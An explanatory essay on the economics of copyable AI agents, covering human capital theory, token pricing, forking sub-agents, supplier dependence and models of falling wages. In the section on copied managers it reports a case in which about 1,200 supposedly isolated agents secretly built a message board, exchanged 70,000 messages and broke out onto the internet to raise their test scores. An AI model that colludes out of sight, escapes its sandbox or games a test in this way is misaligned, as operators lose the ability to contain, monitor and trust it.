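# Copyable AI workers and the economics of skilled work

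## How skill is paid for in people and in AI models

A copyable AI worker is a trained AI model doing a job that would otherwise require a skilled person, such as writing software or checking a contract. An engineer builds up skill over many years and can use it in only one place at a time. A developer trains a model once, and anyone with the model and enough computer chips can then run thousands of equally skilled sessions at once and shut them down when the work is finished. Economists disagree about how this affects wages, growth and the number of jobs. Much of the disagreement stems from older ideas about what skill costs, who pays for it, and how they recover the money.

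In Book I of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith compared a man educated at great expense to an expensive machine. The machine's buyer expects it to earn back its price, with an ordinary profit, before it wears out. The educated man's work has to repay his education in the same way, and reasonably soon, since nobody knows how long he will live. Smith thought this explained why skilled workers earn the common wage plus enough to repay their training.

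### One engineer, from school to full speed

Economists now call this kind of skill human capital. It comes from schooling and experience and pays off over a career, as an investment does. Several parties pay for a software engineer's skill, one after another.

Public money covers 90% of spending on primary and secondary schools across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to the OECD's *How is tertiary education financed?*, which uses figures for 2022. At university, private sources cover almost a third, and about two-thirds of that comes from households, so families pay roughly a fifth of the total. Countries vary widely around these averages, with the government paying 94% of the cost of higher education in Norway and 43% in the United Kingdom.

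All of these figures count what schools and universities spend, but not the earnings students give up while they study, which are a large cost. The economist Gary Becker treated these forgone earnings as a cost like any other in *Investment in Human Capital* (1994), a chapter first published in 1962.

An employer then pays to recruit the worker. In the 2026 benchmarking survey by SHRM, the American association of personnel managers, the median time from opening a non-executive vacancy to an accepted offer was 39 days, and the median cost was about $1,300 per hire. These figures cover every kind of non-executive job. The cost includes items such as advertisements, agency fees and recruiters' pay, but not the hours that senior engineers spend interviewing candidates, so hiring an engineer probably costs a good deal more.

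The employer also pays a full salary during the first months, when a new hire produces less than full output. Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues studied this at Microsoft in *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, using records of code changes in eight product groups and a survey that 411 developers completed. They counted new hires as up to speed once they reached the average output of existing staff, measured by the number of changes submitted, lines altered and files touched. They withheld the exact durations for confidentiality but say the process takes weeks or months. Experience elsewhere helps less than one might expect, because tools and processes differ between companies. Of the 405 developers who answered a question about missing documentation, 267 thought it had delayed their first contribution.

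Developers interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) mostly said they felt settled after two to six months. One experienced developer felt confident after a month and fully in control of the work after two. People new to the profession generally needed at least a month longer than that.

AI tools may be shortening this stage. Reock (2026), in *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI*, used data from 400 companies collected by DX, a firm that measures developer productivity. Developers who used AI every day took an average of 33 days to get ten changes accepted into their company's code, less than half the figure for early 2024. Reock concedes that this measure is narrow, since it doesn't cover the quality of the changes or how well the newcomer understands the system. A developer could get ten changes accepted in a month and still take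 half a year to feel settled.

Eventually the engineer leaves. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026* gives the figure for American employees in its title. For computer and mathematical occupations, the Bureau's *Median years of tenure with current employer* gives 4.3 years in January 2024. Both figures measure how long people have been in their current jobs so far, not how long they stay in total. The employer keeps the code and notes the engineer wrote, but the engineer takes the skill with them. The employer then has to advertise the job again, and the replacement is slow at first.

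### Who pays for skill that can walk away

Employers know this will happen, and it affects what they are willing to teach. Becker distinguished general training, which raises a worker's output in many firms, from specific training, which raises output more in the firm that provides it than anywhere else. A machinist's army training is general because it is just as useful in a steelworks. An engineer's knowledge of a common programming language is also general, but knowing why one company's billing system treats certain customers differently is specific.

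Suppose a firm pays to teach a general skill. The worker is now worth more to every employer, by the same amount, and rivals will bid the wage up to match. The firm then has to pay the higher wage or lose the worker, and in both cases it gets nothing back for the training. So in a competitive labour market a firm will offer general training only if the trainee pays for it, which trainees do by accepting low wages while they learn. Becker writes this as

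W₀ = MP₀′ − C

where W₀ is the wage during training, MP₀′ is what the trainee could have produced by simply working, and C is the full cost of the training, lost output included. A trainee who could produce 100 a day, and whose training costs 30 a day, earns 70.

The armed forces paid for training in skills that civilian firms wanted, then paid the trained people less than civilian firms did, so they attracted recruits easily but struggled to keep them. When Becker was writing, well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the military.

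No rival will pay extra for specific skill, so the worker has little reason to bear the whole cost of training. Whichever side pays the whole cost also loses its investment if the other ends the job. In Becker's account, the worker and the firm therefore share both the cost and the return. If the firm collects a fraction *a* of the return, it pays the same fraction of the cost, and the training wage becomes MP₀′ − (1 − *a*)C. Both sides then have a reason to stay together. The firm pays its specifically trained staff somewhat more than they could get elsewhere and hesitates to lay them off in a short slump, because they might not come back.

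The theory fits the engineer's history fairly well. The state, the family and the student pay for the general part, and the employer pays for most of the months spent learning its own systems. It fits a beginner's first job less well, because general craft and knowledge of the firm's code are learned together and it is hard to say who pays for which. The theory also assumes that trainees can afford to live on a reduced wage. Becker acknowledged that many people have trouble financing an investment in themselves, and he suggested loan insurance and subsidies to help.

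Workers are willing to put their own money and years into training because nobody can use a skill without the consent of the person who has it. A trained worker needs no legal protection to keep others from using that skill, whereas an inventor may need a patent.

### One model and its copies

An AI model that writes software is a very long list of numbers called weights, which start as random values. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and a program adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word on average, and companies also meter and price AI use by the token. In later stages, the developer gives the model tasks, such as fixing faulty code, and adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. When training ends,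 the weights hold everything the model has learned.

Running the finished model is called inference. The chips combine the weights with the text so far to produce one token, add it to the text, then repeat the process for the next token. A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model. An AI agent is a copy that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The agent produces a command, the tool executes it, and the result is added to the text. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Training and inference both use compute, the processing capacity of AI chips.

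It is easy to run three different costs together here.

**Training the model** is the large cost. The research group Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. The developer pays this cost once per model, however much work the model then does.

**Copying the weights** costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a consumer disk. A network link carrying ten gigabits a second would transfer it in under 15 minutes. The engineer's history has no equivalent step, because one person's knowledge can't be copied directly into another.

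**Running a copy** costs money every time. According to Epoch AI, each instance of a leading model takes a few dozen GPUs. One set of chips loaded with the weights can usually serve many sessions at once, so a single copy needs only a share of the chips, along with electricity, for as long as it runs. Doubling the number of copies doing the same work roughly doubles the chip time needed.

An employer using an AI model pays mostly for running it, plus some of the cost of training it. People who call AI ruinously expensive are often thinking of the training, while those who call it practically free are often thinking of copying the model file.

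Economists would call the training a fixed cost, one that stays the same however much the model produces. The running cost of one more hour is a marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. A little algebra shows how far this is from Smith's educated man. Leave interest aside, and let *u* be the common hourly wage, *T* the cost of training one person and *H* the hours that person will work in a career. Then

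cost of an hour of skilled human work ≈ *u* + *T*/*H*

Hiring a hundred engineers changes nothing, because there are now a hundred trainings to repay out of a hundred careers. For a model, let *m* be the cost of running one copy for an hour, *F* the cost of training, and *N* the hours worked by all the copies together:

cost of an hour of AI work ≈ *m* + *F*/*N*

Suppose training a model costs as much as running it for a million hours. If the copies work a million hours in total, training doubles the cost of each hour. If they work a hundred million hours, it adds 1%. The hourly running cost *m* is the same however many copies there are.

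Developers tend to replace models long before an engineer would retire, so the hours in *N* have to come from many copies working at once. Developers also have some choice about how to divide the total cost between *F* and *m*. According to Epoch AI, they can pay more at the start to make each copy cheaper to run, either by training a smaller model for longer than would otherwise be efficient or by training it on the output of a larger one. They can also spend less on training and more on running, by having a cheaper model reason at length or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Epoch AI expects such trades to work over a few orders of magnitude and then to give diminishing returns.

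### The idea and the hour

*Endogenous Technological Change*, by the economist Paul Romer (1990), describes this difference as one between rival and non-rival goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a parking space. An hour of an engineer's time is also rival, because the engineer cannot be in two places or solve many problems at once. A design is non-rival because any number of factories can use it at the same time.

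Romer's example is a company that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make it. To double its output, the company needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need to design the drive again.

Romer grouped the ability to add with the factory and the workers, rather than with designs. Reproducing an existing design costs little compared with creating it, but "Training the second person to add is as costly as training the first." Human capital is also lost when its owner dies, while a design survives. Twenty-five years later, Romer's *Human Capital and Knowledge* attributed the difference to the physical form of skill, which consists of connections between neurons in one brain. People can write some of it down, and anyone can copy the book, but each reader has to turn the text back into skill through education.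 Romer described both writing skill down and learning it from text as complex and costly. Building expert systems, programs meant to capture what a specialist knows, proved much harder than their early builders had imagined.

A trained model removes most of the second step. Training turns a vast amount of written knowledge into working skill once, at great expense, and stores the result in a file of weights. The weights are like Romer's design, because a thousand companies can use them at once without interfering with each other or paying for another training run. A running copy is like the engineer's hour, because chips being used to repair one company's software cannot work on another's at the same time, and the time they spend cannot be recovered.

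An engineer owns their skill without any help from the law. An AI model's skill is in its weights, a file that anyone with a copy and the necessary chips can use, so the developer has to keep others out with secrecy, security and legal protection. Some developers publish their weights instead. A developer that wants to recover its fixed cost also has to charge more for an hour of work than the marginal cost of running the model. As Romer argued, a firm needs enough control over its design to charge that margin.

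In Becker's terms, the skill in a model's weights is mostly general. A newly trained model can write good code, but its training did not cover the odd rule in one company's billing system. In ordinary use, working on that system does not change the weights, so what a copy finds there stays in the text of its session unless somebody saves it. The company can write the rule down once and give the note to every copy it starts, but it pays for the tokens each time a copy processes the note.

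## Hiring and discarding AI workers on demand

A firm that needs an AI model's skill for one afternoon can rent copies of the model and pay only while they run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells one such service. It charges the usual token rates plus $0.08 for each hour a session is active, and nothing while the session is idle (Kaur, 2026, *Claude Managed Agents Pricing*). Alibaba Cloud prices its agents similarly, at half a yuan per running hour plus the cost of the model.

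### The life of a session

The firm's software sends a request to the supplier, whose chips already hold the model's weights in memory. The supplier opens a session, which starts as little more than an empty text and a list of permissions and doesn't need a new set of weights.

The agent then receives a briefing. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for the company's coding agent Claude Code, this includes standing instructions about the agent's role, a message describing the task, the project's own notes, and a snapshot of the code's recent history. The hiring firm also chooses the agent's tools. For instance, an agent that reviews code may have permission to read files but not to change them.

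The session's text, called the context, holds all the information the agent has about this particular job. If it grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that.

For *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) collected 393 records of real coding sessions at SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, and replayed them on different chips. Such sessions run to tens or hundreds of exchanges. On one large model, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of context (roughly 66,000 words) and produced 413 tokens of new text (about 300 words). The chips had already processed most of that context on an earlier turn. The supplier stores the intermediate results in a cache so that the chips do not have to repeat the work.

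An agent can also start other agents. A sub-agent normally begins with a fresh context. It gets a briefing like the one described above, including a task message the first agent writes, but does not see the first agent's conversation. It might run a long set of tests and report only the failures, which keeps thousands of lines of output out of the first agent's context. Claude Code allows 20 sub-agents at once by default, in up to three layers, and does not limit the total per session.

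When the job is done, the agent hands over its files or report and the session ends. The context, including the approaches that failed and the agent's reasons for choosing one fix over another, is lost unless somebody saves it.

A firm can keep much of what an agent has learned if it plans ahead. The agent can write notes for the next session to load at the start, and Claude Code can give a sub-agent its own lasting memory. Claude Code also stores a transcript, which it deletes after 30 days by default. Until then, most finished sub-agents can resume from the transcript with their full history. A developer can also train the model on records of past work, so that every later copy starts with the lesson in its weights. Training costs more and produces a new version of the model.

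### Copying a worker halfway through a job

Suppose an agent has spent an hour reading a company's billing code and now understands it. If the company wants ten agents who understand the code, the software can copy the first agent's context and start nine more sessions from the same point. A human engineer would have to explain the code to nine colleagues.

In Claude Code, a fork is a copy of an agent that keeps the background the agent already has. Anthropic recommends forks when a fresh sub-agent would need too much background, or when the user wants to try several approaches from one starting point. A fork also costs less than a new sub-agent that needs the same background, because it reuses the cache. At $5 per million tokens, a 100,000-token briefing costs $0.50 for the first agent. If the cache cuts the price by 90%, the same briefing costs $0.05 for each fork.

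Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) observe in *Transformative AI and Firms* that a model, like a person, has tacit knowledge, meaning skill it cannot put into words, but that anyone can transfer the model's tacit knowledge by copying its weights. Forking an agent also transfers what it has learned on the job, which is roughly what Becker called specific skill, along with any misunderstanding in its context. The forks then learn separately, so one learns what another has found only if somebody passes it on.

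### What it costs to let a worker go

An employer who hires a person also takes on the cost of dismissing them. British law gives an employee with ten years' service at least ten weeks' notice, and redundancy pay if the job disappears. American federal law requires neither for most individual dismissals, though many employers offer severance pay. Employers also pay staff for idle hours in quiet periods and may pay overtime in busy ones. For most hourly-paid Americans, overtime is one and a half times the normal wage for hours beyond 40 in a week. Using contractors avoids some of these costs, but contractors often charge more per hour and set a minimum booking. An employer who cuts staff and later needs them back has to pay again for recruitment and for the first weeks, when new staff work slowly.

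An employer can end an agent session without notice or severance pay. Anthropic bills running time to the millisecond, according to Finout's *Anthropic Just Launched Managed Agents*, so an employer can hire an agent for a very short time. To start again next month, the employer only has to brief the agent again.

Economists call the expense of hiring and firing an adjustment cost. Many of their models treat labour as easy to adjust and capital as slow and expensive to change. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that both assumptions may need to be reconsidered, because advanced AI would turn some human know-how into capital that a firm can add and drop freely. In Becker's account, firms keep trained staff through a short slump for fear of losing them, but a firm with good notes has no such reason to keep an AI agent running.

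### Two hundred workers for three hours

An insurer might have to check 12,000 claims against its policies on the last day of each month, in the three hours before a filing deadline. If a skilled person needs three minutes per claim, the job takes 600 hours of work, or 200 people for three hours. The deadline makes the job expensive, because four full-time employees could do it if they had the whole month.

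If the insurer kept 200 full-time employees for this job alone, at 150 hours a month each, it would pay for 30,000 hours and use 2% of them. In practice it would either take people off other work, losing three hours of that work per person, or book contractors. If contractors charge $75 an hour with a four-hour minimum, which leaves an hour for briefing, the monthly bill is $60,000. That assumes the same 200 people are free on the last day of every month. If 50 are unavailable, and replacing each costs as much as SHRM's median hire, that adds $65,000.

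Finout repeats Anthropic's example of an agent coding for an hour with 50,000 tokens in and 15,000 out, which costs $0.705 on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Six hundred such hours cost $423. This is light use, though, because the median request in the sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed had more context than the whole hour in this example. An hour with 100 requests of that size would cost about $7.50 if 95% of the context came from the cache at a tenth of the price.

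| Way of staffing the job | Hours paid for each month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 full-time staff at $50 an hour | 30,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 200 contractors at $75 an hour | 800 | $60,000 |
| 200 agents, heavy use | 600 | about $4,500 |
| 200 agents, light use | 600 | $423 |

The wages here are invented, and the calculations assume that an agent checks a claim as quickly and as well as a person does. The insurer would also want people to recheck a sample. Rechecking one claim in twenty would take 30 hours and cost $1,500 at the staff rate, which could be more than the agents cost. Somebody has to write the instructions too, and all 200 agents will follow any mistake in them.

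*Pricing & Limits*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's hosted service, gives a cap of 60 requests a minute for creating things such as sessions, so starting 200 agent sessions would take under four minutes. Giving the whole job to one agent with sub-agents would be slower. mcp.directory's *Running Claude Code agents in parallel* reports that a scripted run can have at most 16 agents at once, and 16 agents working at human speed would need more than 37 hours for the job.

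In this example, the idle time has moved from the insurer to the supplier, which has to own or rent chips around the clock and recover the cost of quiet hours in its prices. The supplier can do this more cheaply than the insurer could, because its customers are busy at different times. This advantage is smaller on the last day of the month, when many firms close their books.

### Spurs and copied managers

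The economist Robin Hanson worked out much of this pattern before such agents existed. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future economy of brain emulations, or ems, which are hypothetical computer models of particular human brains, with the same memories and habits as the originals. An em with too much to do makes a "spur", a copy that starts at the beginning of the working day and ends or retires by the close of it. A retired em runs very slowly, which costs little. In Hanson's account, spurs do most of the work, and many of their tasks take about an hour of subjective time.

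Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. The saving could come from not running workers during their time off, since an em that works 12 hours a day still uses hardware in its evenings, whereas a spur starts fresh and stops when the work is done. The drawback is that nobody benefits later from what the spur learned, though this is sometimes useful. For example, a police spur could search private records, report only the crimes it found, and then end.

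In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson describes "spurs", which are copies of emulated human brains (ems) made for a short task. A forked agent is fairly close to a spur because it starts with everything the original knew, while an ordinary sub-agent starts with only a short brief. Hanson expected ems to arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. So far nobody has emulated a human brain, but firms already rent AI agents by the hour. The book's best-known economic claim, that wages would fall close to the cost of running an em, depends on further assumptions about competition.

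In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extends the idea of copying workers to managers. He was writing about future AI that can do almost anything a person can, and gave only a 25% chance that his picture was roughly right. He argues that the head of Google cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so the company relies on layers of managers who pass up filtered reports and may have aims of their own. An AI chief executive could run as many copies of itself as the firm had chips for. These copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every change to the code. A firm could also copy a whole team that worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once.

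In Patel's account, the copies then pass what they have learned to a central model, through summaries or direct changes to its weights. Running that model might be worth $100 billion a year to a company like Google, since one good decision could be worth billions. Firms would probably grow much larger. Patel doubts that one would inevitably take over the economy, because firms still need profits and losses to tell whether their internal planning is working.

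Some of this already exists on a small scale. A Claude Code user can save a specialised sub-agent's description as a file, which colleagues can use to start the same sub-agent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, Atlassian's customers can assign tasks to hosted agents from Jira, the company's work-tracking software. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of sub-agents and check their work. Anthropic also supplies a research workflow in which agents cross-check claims and drop those that fail.

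The merging remains conjecture. In these products agents exchange text, and a summary leaves out most of what the sub-agent saw. None of them provides a manager that has absorbed information from across a whole company. According to mcp.directory, even running agents side by side is counterproductive when they have to make closely connected edits, though it helps with independent work that mostly involves reading.

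Patel also expects copied managers to have no aims except the firm's. This seems doubtful, because agents can cooperate closely on something their operator does not want. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, describes a case in which about 1,200 agents, supposedly sealed off from one another, had the task of getting the highest score on a test. They built a message board inside a shared software store, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and broke out onto the internet to look for information that would help their scores.

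### Depending on the supplier

A single supplier controls every copy of a model, so it can change how all of them behave, raise their price or withdraw them overnight. A firm with two hundred human contractors would not face such changes from all of them at once. When the supplier replaces the model with a new version, instructions that worked last month may need rewriting.

The supplier can also change what the work costs. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* describes how Anthropic barred people from running outside agent software on flat-rate consumer subscriptions. Many had done so to save on token charges, and had to switch to access billed by the token.

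A firm can lose access to its AI workers altogether. Anthropic reserves the right to "throttle, suspend, or terminate" access for customers who break its rules, according to *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* adds that this can happen without advance notice. In February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, ConductAtlas noted that defence contractors and federal agencies using Claude had to find alternatives.

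Using a model with published weights removes much of this risk, because the firm can keep the file and run the same version for as long as it likes, but it then needs chips to run the model on. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model of this kind, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Quilici and colleagues report that it does not fit on a single server of Nvidia's B200 chips. An insurer that bought servers for a three-hour job would again pay for idle time, though it could rent them by the hour from a cloud company. A cheaper precaution is to keep the notes and instructions in plain text and test them now and then on another supplier's model.

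### Could discarding a copy wrong it?

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added a rule against abusive behaviour toward its models, effective from 12 November. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the rule bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic enforces it with a tool that lets the model end the conversation. Because ending a session is the remedy under this rule, a firm that closes 200 sessions after a job does not break it.

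Anthropic is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count for their own sake, but considers the possibility serious enough to justify caution. Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, rejects this because he thinks AIs feel nothing and cannot suffer, and so cannot be wronged. Claude's stated uncertainty about its own status is not evidence either way, because Anthropic trained it on a document in which the company expresses the same uncertainty. Suleyman also fears that a model trained to think it may have rights would be much harder to control.

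Anyone who thinks an AI might matter morally has to decide whether it is the model or the session that matters. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model about its preferences, which treats the model as the thing that retires. Hanson expects ems to see a spur's end as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as a death. But an em that makes a spur carries on with all its earlier memories, whereas when an agent's session ends, the same weights go on running elsewhere but perhaps no other copy has any information about the job. If the software has kept the transcript, the firm can resume the session.

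## The view that pay falls to the cost of running a copy

If a firm can add a skilled worker for the price of some computer time, people doing the same work will find it hard to charge much more. On this view, pay for any job that a copy can do falls towards the cost of running the copy, however long a person has to train for the job. Most people who hold the view also expect the world as a whole to become much richer.

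### The contract lawyer

Hanson (1994) made this argument in *If Uploads Come First* about brain emulations, which he then called uploads. Engineers would record every small unit of one person's brain, with its connections, and simulate them on a computer. They would need to know how the small units behave but not how the brain as a whole thinks, much as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works.

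An upload and all its copies would keep the original person's skills. No copy would need a childhood or professional training, so the number of workers could grow as fast as people could build and pay for the hardware.

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with no possessions and no job, but it could earn a lawyer's wage, and she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Suppose a copy is content to live on $20,000 a year and the loan costs another $10,000. Another copy is worth making at a wage of $150,000, and even at $50,000. The copying stops when there are so many contract lawyers that the wage has dropped to about $30,000.

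Most uploads might refuse to do this, but Hanson's argument requires only that a few accept and don't collude to keep wages up. Many lawyers who wanted more than $30,000 would lose their jobs, and a large share of the remaining lawyers would be copies of one woman. The same would happen in other trades, because a copy could borrow money to learn a skill that no upload had yet.

Over the last few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, so wealth per person has risen. Hanson thought copying would reverse this. He also expected it to change the kind of people who made up the workforce, since the capable uploads willing to accept the lowest pay would multiply fastest, and lenders would seek them out. In *AI is Acceleration*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, he still expected subsistence wages to return eventually.

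Total wealth would still rise, because far more workers would be producing things. Hanson expected people's ability to earn wages to lose value, but company shares, property and other assets to gain more than enough to make up for it. Someone with diversified investments, including shares in firms that lent to uploads, could stop working and keep getting richer. Hanson advised his readers to start diversifying, and thought governments would do better to tax uploads and compensate people who lost out than to ban copying.

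### From uploads to AI models

Some of Hanson's steps are simpler for AI models, which own nothing, take out no loans and don't weigh up whether a copy's life would be worth living. A copy of a model arrives trained, as an upload would, and an employer can rent the chips by the hour without arranging a loan. Employers don't have to find the rare lawyer who is content with $20,000, because a model has no living standard to protect. Its price can fall as low as the cost of the chips and electricity.

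The economist Bryan Caplan thought even emulations would end up close to this. In a 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, he asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy "humble workaholics" who served without complaint. If they did, he argued, Hanson had exaggerated the difference between emulations and AI in general.

Hanson's argument about competition applies less well to AI models. His uploads undercut one another because each wants the job, but a single developer sets the price for every copy of an AI model, so the copies don't bid against each other. A developer with the only model that could do contract law might charge slightly less than a human lawyer and keep the difference between that price and the running cost. Lawyers would lose work, but their clients would save very little. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that software companies can also reproduce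 their products cheaply, and that a few companies have come to dominate many kinds of software. Hanson suggested that a family of uploads might limit its own numbers and sell its labour well above marginal cost, to recover what it had spent on training. The price of AI work can fall to the running cost only if rival developers have comparable models, or if someone publishes weights that anyone with enough chips can run.

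The largest difference between uploads and AI models is in what a copy can do. A good enough upload can do everything the original person could. A lawyer's upload would know how to calm an angry client and remember last year's negotiations. An AI model that drafts contracts well may be poor at both. Hanson wrote about uploads because he thought designing an intelligent system from scratch might be extremely hard. He later guessed that, at the rate of progress at the time, machines would take two to four centuries to match people in most areas of AI research. That guess now looks too long, but his argument still applies to AI models only in jobs where a copy can do everything the employer is paying for.

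### A formula for pay

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview that is now on the Gizmodo website, Hanson gave a rule for the wage in each type of job. With letters added, it is

*w* = *m* + *F*/*n* + *p*

where *w* is the pay per job and *p* is the extra payoff needed to get a second competitor to enter. The other two terms are the running cost and the shared training cost, as in the earlier formula for an hour of AI work, except that *F* is now the cost of training for one type of job and *n* counts trained copies instead of hours. Suppose that running a copy for a year costs $10,000, that training costs $1 million and has to pay for itself within the year, and that the premium is $500.

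| Trained copies | Training cost per copy | Yearly pay per job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,010,500 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $20,500 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $10,600 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $10,501 |

At a million copies, only cheaper hardware or a smaller premium can reduce the pay much further.

The premium exists because a second developer risks not recovering the cost of training. The first developer to train a model for a job can charge nearly as much as people do. A rival will spend another $1 million only if it expects to earn the money back after both have cut their prices. In a job with few customers, the rival would have few copies to spread that cost over, so the premium could be large and the price could stay high for years.

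A person doing the same job to the same standard would also earn about *w*, and the formula has no term for the cost of that person's training. Adam Smith's educated man could expect his wage to repay his education because everyone else in the trade had to pay for one too. If a lawyer competes with a million copies that share a single training cost, the lawyer's wage may never repay the cost of a law degree.

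Hanson accepts that minimum wage laws could hold pay above this level. He thinks that places with such laws would be at a disadvantage in a very competitive world, and that employers would be tempted to run hidden copies.

According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. But a benchmark is much narrower than a job, and firms often respond to falling prices by buying a better model, so what they pay for an hour of work can fall much more slowly.

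### Rising pay, then falling pay

Machines have replaced workers for two centuries without lowering pay in the long run. Marginal Revolution's *Giant fire-breathing robots with rocket boots and laser eyes* (2006) makes this objection to Hanson, noting that real wages have risen over every thirty-year span since the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson had already built a model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* in which wages rise for a long time before they fall.

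In the model, a computer can replace a person within a job, but work done well in one job makes work in other jobs more valuable. For example, software that searches a million documents overnight replaces the clerks who used to do it, but makes the lawyer who argues the case more productive. While computers do only a few jobs, the gain to workers in other jobs outweighs the effect of replacement, and pay rises. Once computers can do nearly all jobs, there are few left in which people benefit.

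In the simplest version, Hanson writes output as

*Y* = *A* · *L*ᵅ · *K*ᵝ · *M*ᵞ

where *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, such as factories and roads. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first the machines cost too much, so nobody builds any. Then computer prices fall far enough to make them worthwhile.

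From that point, investors can buy ordinary computers or machine workers, and they will buy both only if both earn the same return. As computers get cheaper, each computer or machine worker needs to earn less to justify its price. A machine worker's earnings are its wage, and since people and machine workers are interchangeable in this model, human pay falls with the price of computers.

Hanson tried figures he considered conservative. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. He set the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for general capital and 0.02 for computers. Before machine workers arrive, output grows by 4.3% a year, and pay rises by about 2.8% a year, in line with output per person. After they arrive, output grows by 45% a year, doubling every 18 months, while pay halves every two years.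 Someone who earned $50 an hour at the start of this decline would earn about $1.56 ten years later.

In a more gradual version, computers take over a range of jobs one by one, beginning with those where people have the smallest advantage. Pay keeps rising while plenty of jobs remain and falls near the end. The middle of the process could be quick. Suppose a person's advantage over a computer is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way along the range as in a job one-quarter of the way along. Computers could then go from doing a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years, if their price halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year. But pay might never fall if people's advantage in the last few jobs were unlimited.

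Hanson also allowed for services that customers want only from a human, perhaps for the status of having a real waiter. If such services keep labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero, output still doubles every 27 months, and pay rises with it. The predicted collapse in pay therefore depends a good deal on rich customers having no preference for human service.

Hanson made other assumptions that lower the predicted growth. He assumed diminishing returns even when all inputs increase together, and in the main model he did not let faster growth speed up invention. He also made assumptions that raise it, such as new machines appearing instantly and never wearing out. He cited a projection from historical trends that the economy would switch to doubling every year or two around 2025. This has not happened, though that counts against the date more than against the mechanism.

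### Robots that build robots

In Hanson's model, pay falls because computers keep getting cheaper. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, asked what would happen without any technical progress. They assumed that robots could do every task at some cost, though it might not be worth using them yet. They also assumed a "self-replication condition", under which robots and other machines would produce more robots without human help once machinery became cheap enough compared with labour.

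A person can own any number of machines but can train only one body and brain. If enough people save, the stock of machines grows faster than human skill, and wages rise relative to the cost of machinery. Robots that build robots stay cheap, so replacing people eventually becomes profitable in one occupation after another. The economy keeps growing because a limited supply of workers no longer holds it back. The share of national income that goes to workers tends towards zero.

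Pay may still rise without limit even as workers' share of income falls. If national income grows from 100 to 10,000 while the workers' share drops from 60% to 3%, total pay rises from 60 to 300. Workers are five times better off, though far behind the owners of the machines. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, pay can rise without limit only if there are some essential occupations where people stay very productive compared with robots. For everyone to share in the gain, the cost of switching occupations must also be limited.

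The workers' share need not vanish if robots can't fully reproduce themselves, some sectors aren't fully automated, people can keep improving at one occupation without limit, or richer customers spend more of their money on things that people make.

A falling share is thus a much safer prediction than falling pay. A large supply of cheap robots pushes pay down in a single line of work, but it may not do so across the whole economy. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), the economist Trammell considers the common intuition that nobody will pay a person a decent wage if a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. This overlooks the fact that if a kilowatt-hour can do valuable skilled work, it becomes valuable itself, and the owner of the power station can charge a lot for it.

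Pay could therefore equal the cost of running a copy and still be high. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows this in a model where computers can do every kind of work given enough compute. A worker's pay settles at or below the value of the compute needed to replace them. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes three hours on a chip, and each chip-hour could produce $20 of output elsewhere, the accountant can earn up to $60 an hour. If better software cuts the three hours to six minutes, the limit drops to $2. Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually stop, and finds that average pay ends up higher than before the machines arrived, even as labour's share of income goes to zero.

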